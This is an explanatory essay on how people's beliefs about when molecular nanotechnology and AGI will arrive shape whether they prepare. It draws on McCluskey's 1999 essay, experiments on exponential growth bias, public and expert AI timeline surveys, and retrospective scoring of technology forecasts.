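# How beliefs about when a transformative technology will arrive affect preparation for it

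## What is the claim that timelines decide who prepares?

A timeline is a person's belief about when a technology will arrive. It can be a single date or a set of probabilities over many dates, including some probability of "never". Timelines matter most for a transformative technology, one that people expect to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, because preparing for such a change may take many years and has to begin before the technology exists. Preparation means spending money, time or effort before a technology arrives to reduce its risks or gain from it, and it includes study and planning. The main cases are molecular nanotechnology, which had a small, committed following in the 1980s and 1990s, and artificial intelligence.

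Peter McCluskey wrote *Thoughts on getting the attention of ordinary people for far-out ideas* (1999) for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, K. Eric Drexler's nanotechnology organization. He wanted to explain why most people who heard about nanotechnology did nothing about it. He argued that they compare the predicted change with past technological changes and conclude that a revolution of that size will take a century or so. Someone who believes this feels no urgency about checking whether it is true.

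He had gone through it himself. When he first read *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book in which Drexler presented nanotechnology to general readers, he thought the technology was a century away, and he didn't seriously doubt that for about ten years. He thought the biggest reason he changed his mind was hearing smart people mention a company called Zyvex without treating it as a joke. According to Zyvex Labs' *Photo Panorama*, the software entrepreneur Jim Von Ehr founded Zyvex in 1997 to develop manufacturing with atomic precision, so the dates roughly fit this account.

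McCluskey's century is an example of a default timeline, which is the timeline a person forms on first hearing of a technology, before studying the evidence. Specialists have usually studied the evidence, and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) have often done so by the time they answer a question about a technology. Their timelines are therefore poor evidence of what a newcomer believes.

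### Molecular manufacturing and AGI

The essay uses "nanotechnology" in its original, narrower sense of molecular manufacturing, which excludes carbon nanotubes and other materials now called nanotechnology. Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules exactly, and an assembler is the programmable molecular machine that would do the building. Drexler (2023), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, contrasts "bulk technology", which handles atoms and molecules in masses, with molecular technology, which would handle them individually and with control. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares the idea to arranging Lego blocks and lists products that would be lighter, stronger, smarter, cheaper and cleaner. Drexler expected assemblers within about thirty years of 1986. McCluskey (2022), in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*,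 acknowledged that this forecast failed.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do almost everything a human mind can. Surveys define it differently, so two groups that give different dates for "AGI" may have different events in mind.

### Possible, and soon

McCluskey's main complaint was that hardly any of nanotechnology's advocates had tried to get people thinking about when the technology would affect their lives. Foresight had put much effort into showing that a nanotechnology revolution was physically possible, and he thought *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book, had done as much to change expert opinion on that point as any book could. But he considered this "only half the battle". Foresight's public language at the time partly supports him. Its announcement of *The Seventh Foresight Conference* (1999) predicted a profound change in manufacturing "over the next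 few decades" but gave no more specific date.

A person can believe that a technology is possible without believing that it will arrive soon. Someone who accepts that nothing in physics forbids an assembler but expects none before 2100 has, on McCluskey's account, no more reason to hurry than someone who thinks the whole idea absurd. One reader who commented on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* held that nanotechnology is possible but will take much longer than people think. The organizers of a discussion on runaway AI at Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) asked participants to grant two separately listed assumptions: that AI with human-level intelligence is possible, and that it is likely within 5 to 30 years.

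McCluskey was probably too confident that the argument about possibility was nearly won. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes one encouraging sign, a Foresight conference that had attracted prestigious chemists and a Nobel laureate in physics after years of struggling for respect. But scientists could speak there without accepting that assemblers were possible. Years later, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed the field and found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing, its near-synonym for molecular manufacturing, was feasible even in principle. A US National Academy of Sciences committee had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them, and the Royal Society was dismissive.

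The claim about timelines is hard to test because somebody who does nothing about nanotechnology may think it is remote or may think it is impossible, and their inaction doesn't show which. A person can also have both doubts. A Forbes article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Zyvex profiled by Forbes* put Zyvex's products at least ten years off, "if they are even possible". Any good test has to measure belief in "never" separately from belief in "not for a century".

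McCluskey blamed many of the troubles of technology forecasting on the wish to say that some event will happen by some year. He argued that Foresight could achieve much of its aim by convincing people that it is "unsafe to assume" there will be no nanotechnology revolution in 20 years, without settling whether the right probability is 50% or 99%. The reasoning seems to be that a person who would prepare at 99% would also prepare at 50%, so people with those two estimates need not agree before they start. That is plausible for steps that take little time or money, such as reading a book, but less obvious for steps that take a lot. McCluskey also does not discuss what a person should do at 5%, which is where many skeptics would place themselves.

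He had three suggestions for shifting people's sense of the date:

- Advocates should talk less about revolution and more about familiar trends such as Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, because a claim about why that trend will continue sounds less incredible.
- They should explain realistic pathways from present tools to an assembler, which he admitted was hard.
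- They should look for signals that listeners cannot wave away as "cheap talk", the economist Robin Hanson's term for statements that cost the speaker nothing; a market in Zyvex stock was one candidate, and Foresight did set up a small betting market at its 1999 gathering, as Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) reports.

The third suggestion came from McCluskey's frustration at having no good way to convince strangers that Von Ehr was serious. McCluskey knew enough about Von Ehr to be confident that Von Ehr was no crackpot and was betting significant amounts of his own money on some sort of assembler within a decade. McCluskey may have been right about Von Ehr's sincerity, but the ten-year forecast was wrong. In March 2004, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Von Ehr announced a new ten-year plan to build an assembler,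 after an earlier and more ambitious one.

### What kind of evidence the essay is

McCluskey calls the essay "somewhat rambling" and meant it to provoke discussion. It is one participant's informal observation and contains no data. There is no survey of people who had heard of nanotechnology, no count of how many thought it was a century away, and no comparison with people who thought it was a decade away. The only case described in any detail is his own, recalled more than ten years after he came across the book.

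He was not a neutral observer either. In an online message a few months earlier, McCluskey (1998), in *Re: NANO: Skeptical MIT Tech Review Interview*, complained that reputable scientists who criticized nanotechnology typically ignored elementary arguments its advocates had made for years. His audience was even more sympathetic to the field. The invitation to one of that year's meetings, Foresight Institute's *1999 Foresight Gathering* (1999), promised 200 "leaders and visionaries" and a weekend on the next thirty years. People at such a meeting may be good judges of why they themselves were persuaded, but they are badly placed to explain why others never got involved. People who thought "a century" in 1986 and never considered the question again did not write essays about it.

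None of this makes the observation wrong. It makes it a hypothesis, and a fairly precise one once its parts are separated.

### Four links, and what would break each

The claim is a chain of four links:

1. A default timeline forms. People who hear of a transformative technology quickly arrive at a rough sense of how far off it is, and the larger the predicted change, the further off they place it. If newcomers' answers swung widely with the wording of the question, or from one week to the next, there would be no timeline for the rest of the chain to hang on. If people did hold stable dates, but gave the same dates for modest changes as for enormous ones, then a default timeline would exist and McCluskey would be wrong about how it forms.
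2. The timeline sets the felt urgency. People who expect the technology in ten years should feel more pressed than people who expect it in a hundred. Finding no difference between them would refute the link. Finding a difference would not quite establish it, because people who are already worried may choose nearer dates. The cleaner test is to give a nearer date to people chosen at random and see whether they feel more urgency than the rest.
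3. Urgency leads to study and preparation. The refuting observation is a group of people who sincerely call the matter pressing and then read, donate, save and plan their careers just as everyone else does.
4. Argument can change the timeline. If people who read a strong case for an earlier date went on to give the same dates as people who read about something unrelated, or moved and then drifted back within weeks, this link would fail.

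In McCluskey's diagnosis, people's first impressions of a technology shape when they expect it to arrive, the expected date shapes how urgent it seems, and urgency shapes whether they act. His cure relies on argument to change the date they expect. That could fail even if the diagnosis is right, since people might neglect a technology because they think it is remote, and no essay might be able to persuade them otherwise. His own history fits the cure poorly, because it was mainly the attitude of people he respected that changed his mind, not an argument about dates. He partly recognized this in his third suggestion.

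The effect of a message about timing also shrinks at each step from belief to action. Suppose, for illustration, that a message changes when half of its readers expect the technology to arrive, that half of those readers feel more urgency, and that half of those act. Each step works fairly well, but only one reader in eight acts, so an organization that judged its campaign by what people did would see very little effect.

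The claim also implies a feedback loop. Urgency is supposed to lead people to study the question, which is how they would normally discover that their default timeline was wrong. Someone who assumes the technology is a century away has no reason to look into it, and so keeps that assumption. If so, a wrong default could last a long time among intelligent people without anyone defending it, much as McCluskey's did.

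The essay contains two other explanations for the same inaction, and they compete with the chain more than McCluskey acknowledges. One is that people have learned to discount technology forecasts heavily and assume that evaluating them is not worth much time. Such people need not believe that the technology is a century away, or have any date in mind. The other, which McCluskey developed from a paper by Hanson, is that much of what people say in public debate serves to show which group they side with. He thought this might explain why people split into "True Believers" in nanotechnology and people who call it science fiction, when honest inquiry should leave many aware that they have not worked out the answer. On that view, stated timelines would correlate with preparation because both follow from allegiance, and changing a person's timeline alone would not change how much they prepare. Only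 experiments that change timelines without changing allegiance can distinguish this from a real effect of timelines.

### Three kinds of preparation

"Preparing" covers activities that require very different amounts of effort, money and commitment, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others. Learning more takes a few hours and commits a person to nothing. Supporting a policy can take even less effort, since it may only mean agreeing with a proposal in a survey. That is preparation only in a weak sense until the person votes, campaigns or gives money because of it. Spending or changing one's own plans means moving savings, choosing another career or funding a laboratory, so a person who has the timeline wrong bears the loss.

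All three appear in *Waking up to AGI* (McCluskey, 2025), a blog post written a quarter of a century after the essay. McCluskey advised readers to buy a book to understand the policy choices they might soon face, to donate to the Center for AI Policy, and to think about how those policies might affect their investments. He had himself given $30,000 to the center, which advised congressional aides. The donation belongs to two of the categories, support for a policy and money spent.

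McCluskey's 1999 essay is mostly about learning. He thought people lacked urgency about "carefully educating themselves", and he recommended talking about Moore's Law because it would give typical people more motivation to read a detailed argument. His claim is most believable when applied to learning, because a distant date gives people a good excuse to put off reading. But researchers can measure support for a policy with a single survey question, while changes in savings or careers take years to show and have many causes. A study that finds more support for regulation among people who expect AGI soon has tested a related but different claim, and perhaps an easier one.

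A long timeline can also deter investors who feel excitement and urgency about a technology. In 2022 McCluskey argued that venture capitalists and large companies were unlikely to pay for the basic research behind assemblers because it might take 10 to 20 years on a typical budget and whoever paid would find it hard to capture the profits.

Foundations face a similar choice. One option Open Philanthropy listed for donors was to simply monitor progress at first, then support research or policy as advanced capabilities came nearer. It also suggested that policy research might be better left until there was more agreement on feasibility. The experts it interviewed thought that someone following the field closely was extremely unlikely to be taken by surprise, unless there was a secret crash program. A funder who waits because it trusts that judgment is following a considered plan, rather than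 showing the complacency that McCluskey described.

The same interviews suggest that beliefs about when a technology will arrive can affect when it does. Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, who gave the shortest timelines, said that atomically precise manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three experts thought it was further away. Because the date depends on investment, it depends partly on what funders believe. If they do not pay for the technology because they think it is remote, it will arrive later, and their timeline will then look like a sound forecast.

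## Where do default timelines come from?

According to McCluskey, people estimate when a technology will arrive from the size of the change it would bring. Someone told that assemblers would transform manufacturing might pick the industrial revolution as the closest match and assume that assemblers would also take a century. This is a crude use of a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one.

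Forecasts based on past cases depend heavily on which case comes to mind, though comparison is a reasonable method for someone who knows nothing else about a technology. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy enormously, and the first bomb was built in 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission in 1938. Using the industrial revolution's century as a timeline also confuses two different periods. The century is how long the change took once it had started, while a timeline is how long people will wait before the technology arrives. A technology could arrive in 15 years and then take a century to spread through the economy, and a person deciding when to prepare mostly needs the first number.

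### Adding and doubling

A person can also arrive at a timeline of about a century by treating exponential growth as linear. Suppose that a technology becomes useful once some measure of capability has improved 32-fold, and that capability doubles every 4 years. That takes five doublings, or 20 years. Now suppose that someone sees capability rise from 1 to 2 in the first 4 years and assumes that it will keep rising by 1 every 4 years. Capability has to rise by 31 to reach 32, so this person expects the wait to be 124 years in total.

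If capability doubles every *d* years, an *n*-fold improvement takes *d* × log₂ *n* years. Someone who assumes that the first gain repeats every *d* years expects it to take *d* × (*n* − 1) years. The two formulas agree for a twofold improvement, but for a 1,024-fold improvement, with the same 4-year doubling, they give 40 years and 4,092 years. Straight-line thinking therefore makes large changes look much more remote than small ones, which is close to the pattern McCluskey described. Someone who reasons correctly about doubling also expects larger changes later, but by a much smaller margin.

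A straight-line forecaster who keeps watching, and who each time projects the most recent gain, will correct most of the error fairly soon:

| Years elapsed | Capability | Gain in the last 4 years | Total wait that a straight line now predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 124 years |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 64 years |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 36 years |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 24 years |

Someone who makes an estimate in year 4, then loses interest and never updates it, will think in year 16 that the technology is 108 years away when it is 4 years away.

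This assumes that the doubling continues, and often it doesn't. If capability doubles twice and then goes back to gaining one unit every 4 years, the 32-fold improvement takes 120 years. The straight-line guess is then off by only 4 years, while the doubling guess is off by 100. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the growth processes they discuss run into some limit, so a logistic curve, which begins like exponential growth and levels off near a ceiling, may describe the long run better. Forecasters can seldom tell from early data which curve a technology is following.

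The straight line therefore deserves more weight when a forecast needs many more doublings than anyone has yet observed, or when nobody has measured a doubling at all, as with molecular manufacturing. Chips had improved regularly for a long time, but there was no series of gradually improving assemblers to extrapolate, and getting from Moore's Law to a machine that places molecules required a further argument. A reader in 1986 could decline to project a doubling onto assemblers without making an arithmetical mistake.

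### Experiments on compounding

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people extrapolate growth, and they call the usual error exponential growth bias. The economists Stango and Zinman define it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*).

In the best-known early experiment, published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a short series of figures that grew exponentially from year to year and asked what the figure would be some years later. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 as an example of such a series. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, and the correct figure five years after the last one is 22,026. Ninety percent of Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects gave less than half the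 correct value.

A simple model, in which people compound growth but far too slowly, fitted their answers. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) describe it in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the true series multiplies by *e*^*b* each year, people act as if it multiplied by α*e*^(β*b*), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would continue the series above at a growth factor of about 1.2 and reach roughly 400 instead of 22,026.

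Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, considers the 1975 study seriously flawed and objects that researchers increasingly cite it. But Schonger and Sele also found the bias when they asked two groups, each of a little over 110 people, how far an infectious disease would spread. Of those told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% showed the bias, and their median answer was 15,000 when the true value was 999,253. The other group was told the same growth rate as a doubling time of three days; 67% showed the bias, and their median answer was 256,000. With slower growth, of 9% a day or a doubling every eight days, the shares fell to 65% and 41%, and the doubling-time group's median answer was slightly too high.

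The form in which people hear about growth makes a large difference. People usually state Moore's Law as a doubling time, which gives some support to McCluskey's advice that advocates talk about Moore's Law. Timmers and Wagenaar also found that people projected decreasing series considerably better than increasing ones. "The cost of a computation keeps halving" may therefore be easier to project than "performance per dollar keeps doubling", though their experiment did not concern technology forecasts.

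People can extend straight-line trends accurately, but they tend to underestimate exponential growth, even while living through it. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots and found their straight-line extrapolations precise and largely unbiased. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each judged 20 figures during the COVID-19 epidemic and still underestimated the growth by a wide margin, most of all when the graph had a linear scale and the epidemic was further along.

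Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) report the experiments most relevant to preparation in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They recruited Americans online in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In the second study, a random half first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly assume steady growth. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than the others did (*p* = 0.019).

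The third study is more convincing. Participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. Some estimated it directly, while others first estimated the numbers for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. The second group gave final estimates 173% higher and expressed more support for distancing and a lockdown (*p* = 0.024). Both groups had the same facts, so alarming news cannot explain the difference. This is decent evidence that correcting people's arithmetic can change what they think society should do. Still, the *p*-values are not strong, Lammers and colleagues measured stated support rather than behavior, and the danger was days away and widely reported.

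They also found that conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. People's sense of how fast something is growing seems to depend partly on whom they listen to, so an account of default timelines based on arithmetic alone is probably incomplete.

A larger gap remains between these experiments and McCluskey's claim. The subjects were given a series or a growth rate and asked for a quantity, whereas a person who hears about nanotechnology has no series and has to come up with a date. The experiments show that people would probably go wrong if they tried to project a doubling trend, but they don't show that newcomers try to project one.

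### Discounting the forecaster

Many newcomers may never consider a trend because they have learned to distrust the person telling them about it. McCluskey offered this distrust as a separate explanation for inaction. It is easy to acquire, since anyone who follows the news for thirty years will hear about many predicted revolutions and see few of them arrive on schedule.

Some of this distrust is rational. Suppose one in twenty such forecasts comes true roughly on time, and evaluating a forecast properly takes ten hours. Someone who evaluates them all spends 200 hours for each one that comes true, and may still misjudge it. Unless knowing early is worth a great deal to that person, ignoring them all is sensible.

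The forecasts may also carry very little information. Enthusiasts have reason to say "soon" whether or not a technology is near, since a near date attracts attention and money. If they would say it either way, hearing it is no reason to change an estimate. Someone who gave assemblers a 5% chance within 20 years before such a lecture should still give them 5% afterward. People who discounted Drexler's forecast of thirty years, or Von Ehr's of ten, were more accurate than people who believed them.

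People who discount forecasts by reflex go wrong in what they assume instead. A record of missed deadlines is a good reason to spread probability over later dates, including the years just after the deadline, but it does not justify near-certainty that nothing will happen for a century. These people also treat careful forecasts the same as careless ones, so they have no way to notice when a forecast deserves more trust. Some skeptical forecasters hold a more considered version of this attitude and start by assuming that the world changes slowly.

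### How the question shapes the answer

Two recent surveys of the public suggest that when people are asked when a transformative technology will arrive, they form much of their answer during the interview rather than reporting a date they already had in mind.

For *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024 and received 1,026 replies, a response rate of about 25%. They first asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, which they treat as a description of AGI. The 28.4% who said yes then chose when this would happen, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years". Their median answer was 11 to 15 years, and only about a fifth chose more than 20. These results do not support the abstract, which puts the expected date of AGI more than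 20 years away.

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report a very different result from the United States. In the mid-2023 wave of their AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, they asked 1,099 adults to guess how many years from now various kinds of AI would exist. Respondents could also say that it had already happened or never would. Excluding those who said "never", the median was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The Sentience Institute, the nonprofit that runs the survey, says it did not define these terms for respondents.

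Specialists' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 AI researchers, in which two descriptions of roughly the same achievement produced dates 69 years apart.

| Who answered | What they had to date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish adults, 2024 | Computers or robots doing all types of jobs as well as humans | 71.6% never; median of the rest, 11–15 years |
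| US adults, 2023 | "AGI", undefined | Median 2 years, leaving out "never" |
| US adults, 2023 | "Human-level AI", undefined | Median 5 years, leaving out "never" |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than humans at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% chance by 2116 |

The researchers' two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation soon afterward. Perhaps researchers think of judges, priests and nursery teachers when asked about "all occupations" but of a list of technical problems when asked about "all tasks." Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that the Swedish question used the wording that makes experts more skeptical.

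That can explain only part of the difference between Sweden and the United States. Swedish respondents had to say whether the technology would arrive at all before estimating when, whereas Americans went directly to a number of years. The estimates should be compared only among people who expect it to arrive, which gives 11 to 15 years in Sweden and two to five in the United States. This is a much less dramatic contrast than "72% never" against "two years". The surveys also differed in country, year, sampling and scale, and nobody has separated these influences.

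Differences within the American survey are easier to interpret. In the main 2023 wave, Anthis and colleagues asked the same 1,169 people about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, in several ways:

- Asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 23.8% said no and 38.0% were not sure.
- Asked how many years it would take, with no option to be unsure, only 10.0% said never, and the median estimate was five years.
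- Asked how likely it was within the next 100 years, they gave an average of 64.1%.

The first result shows that more than a third of Americans had no settled view on whether sentient AI was possible. Most of these people must have given a date or said "already" when the second question required an answer, since asking for a year didn't let them express doubt as asking for a probability had. The second result alone would therefore make Americans seem confident and suggest that they expected sentient AI almost at once.

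Other answers also suggest that people were not working from a detailed picture of the future. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than machines that could do every job (28.4%), although the first seems at least as large a step. Americans expected AGI three years earlier than human-level AI, perhaps because ChatGPT already seemed fairly general to them.

In the Swedish data, people who gave an early date for one development tended to give early dates for the others, with correlations between about 0.37 and 0.70. This held even for developments with little in common, such as medical breakthroughs and the decline of democracy. The simplest explanation is that people have a general sense of how fast AI is moving and apply it to every question, though a tendency to tick the same part of every scale would produce a similar pattern. Education was unrelated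 to the dates, and people who rated their knowledge of AI highly gave about the same date for machines doing every job as people who did not.

### Is "about a century" the usual default?

Neither survey found that the public thinks AGI is a century away. The Swedish survey could not have detected that belief, because its scale stopped at "more than 20 years", and a person who privately thought "a century" might well have answered that AGI would not happen. Respondents to the American survey could type 100, but the typical answer was in single digits. The one figure close to a century, 2116, came from AI researchers rather than the public, and their estimate was 2047 when the question was about tasks.

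The default timeline of a century probably applies only to molecular manufacturing in the 1980s and 1990s, and even there the evidence is McCluskey's memory of his own view and his impression of other people's. A plausible reason AI differs is that people fall back on comparison by size when they have nothing else to go on. In 1986, readers of *Engines of Creation* had only a description of assemblers, whereas by the summer of 2023 Americans who were asked about AI could already have used a chatbot.

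The link between how drastic a change is and how far off people expect it to be holds up better than the specific number of years. In Sweden, 82.6% of respondents expected major medical breakthroughs from AI, and their median estimate was 6 to 10 years. Respondents thought that machines doing every job, a more drastic change, was less likely and further off. Most of the difference was in how many people thought the change would never happen, and only a little was in the dates given by those who expected it. For AI, then, the belief most likely to stop the Swedish public from preparing is that the change will never come. Most of them do not object that it is too far off, so an advocate who argues only about the date would not address their doubts.

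## Are people's timelines usually too long or too short?

Placing drastic changes far in the future is a mistake only if they tend to arrive sooner than people expect. Researchers have compared several collections of old forecasts with what happened. Almost all the forecasts came from specialists, so the results are only indirect evidence about newcomers.

### Scoring old forecasts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts from 16 reports that the UN, NASA, the RAND Corporation and others issued between 1964 and 2000. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, chose the reports partly for their analytical rigor. The study included only forecasts that were made at least ten years ahead and were specific enough to check. Mullins's team could establish the outcomes of 435 of the 761 forecasts that qualified.

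A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 covers ten years, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By that standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Among technology forecasts, 47 of 128 (37%) did.

The success rate was similar for forecasts of different lengths, at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the allowed error grows with the forecast period. A 30-year forecast can be nine years out and still count as a success.

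Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, reports the same balance, but this is weak confirmation because the same firm carried out both studies with similar methods. The balance also leaves out forecasts of events that have never happened, which count as failures but have no actual date to compare with the predicted one. Most of these forecasts were presumably too early, so the real record probably leans further toward timelines that were too short than the even split suggests. On the other hand, technologies that nobody foresaw are also missing from the reports, and people who have not imagined a technology are in effect expecting it too late.

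Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967) is a clearer case of optimism. It listed 100 technical innovations that were "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future* that judges rated fewer than half as good and timely. As Open Philanthropy (2017) points out, Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which makes them look hugely overconfident. But many entries were ambiguous, and the book was unclear about how far its claims were meant as predictions. A list of innovations due "by 2000" can also be wrong only by being too optimistic, since an innovation that arrived decades early would still count as a success.

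Albright judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications to be correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. Fye also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from the data. One possible explanation is Moore's Law, which gave forecasters in computing a steady trend to extend.

Mullins's comparison of methods suggests the same thing, since 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and success rates in the three reports that relied on quantitative trends ranged from 20% to 68%. The gap between the methods may therefore be due as much to which reports were chosen as to the methods themselves.

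### AI in 15 to 25 years

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Most commonly, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts contradicted each other considerably, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish expert predictions from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed.

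The clustering of forecasts around twenty years is suspicious. If people say "about twenty years" in 1970, in 1990 and again in 2010, then nothing they learned in between has affected the answer. Twenty years is also convenient for forecasters, because it is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that they will seldom have to answer for the forecast.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the study's finding about experts and non-experts to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering does not depend on that mistake, but the data behind it are rough. Armstrong explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he had to judge whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. The dataset also includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

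Data from the early decades are especially sparse. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a revised version of the same data, has only six predictions from before 1980, and the people who made them probably expected AI sooner than later forecasters did. Yet when Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted that survey as one prediction. The popular belief that AI researchers have always promised AI in twenty years is therefore based on public statements by a handful of people.

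AI Impacts also found that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, probably because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. Published predictions therefore come mostly from the early end of expert opinion, and it is reasonable to discount them somewhat. But it would be wrong to treat them all as failures, since a prediction made in 2010 for 2030 had not failed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote and has not failed yet.

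### Famous misses

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction nine years later. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

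There are equally good examples of timelines that were too short. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, and seventy years later no fusion plant supplies a grid. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Drexler's thirty-year forecast for assemblers was also too short.

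Collecting more of these stories would not show which error is more common. Suppose that experts dismiss 1,000 proposed technologies and are wrong about ten. Historians write about the ten, and nobody remembers the other 990 because correct dismissals don't make good stories. A reader who knows of ten famous misses can't tell whether the experts were wrong 1% of the time or half the time. People also pick stories that support their views, so advocates of a new technology like to quote Rutherford while skeptics prefer to cite fusion.

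### Forecasts collected in advance

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by gathering forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. In its 2022 tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that could be scored by 2025.

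Four of the questions concerned AI. Three involved benchmarks. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

| Result that AI reached | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
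|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 9% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, since about one in eleven such events should. It is harder to explain four of them happening by luck. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But a general speed-up in language models would raise all four scores, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

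The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air that year was 0.32 million tons and domain experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

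Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

### Scores from 2026

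The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters every month, along with members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders have warned of. Few of the questions have reached their deadlines, but the panel's forecasts on two questions about near-term capabilities already look too cautious.

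In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader commented on the report that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together already solved three, which makes the jump look smaller. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

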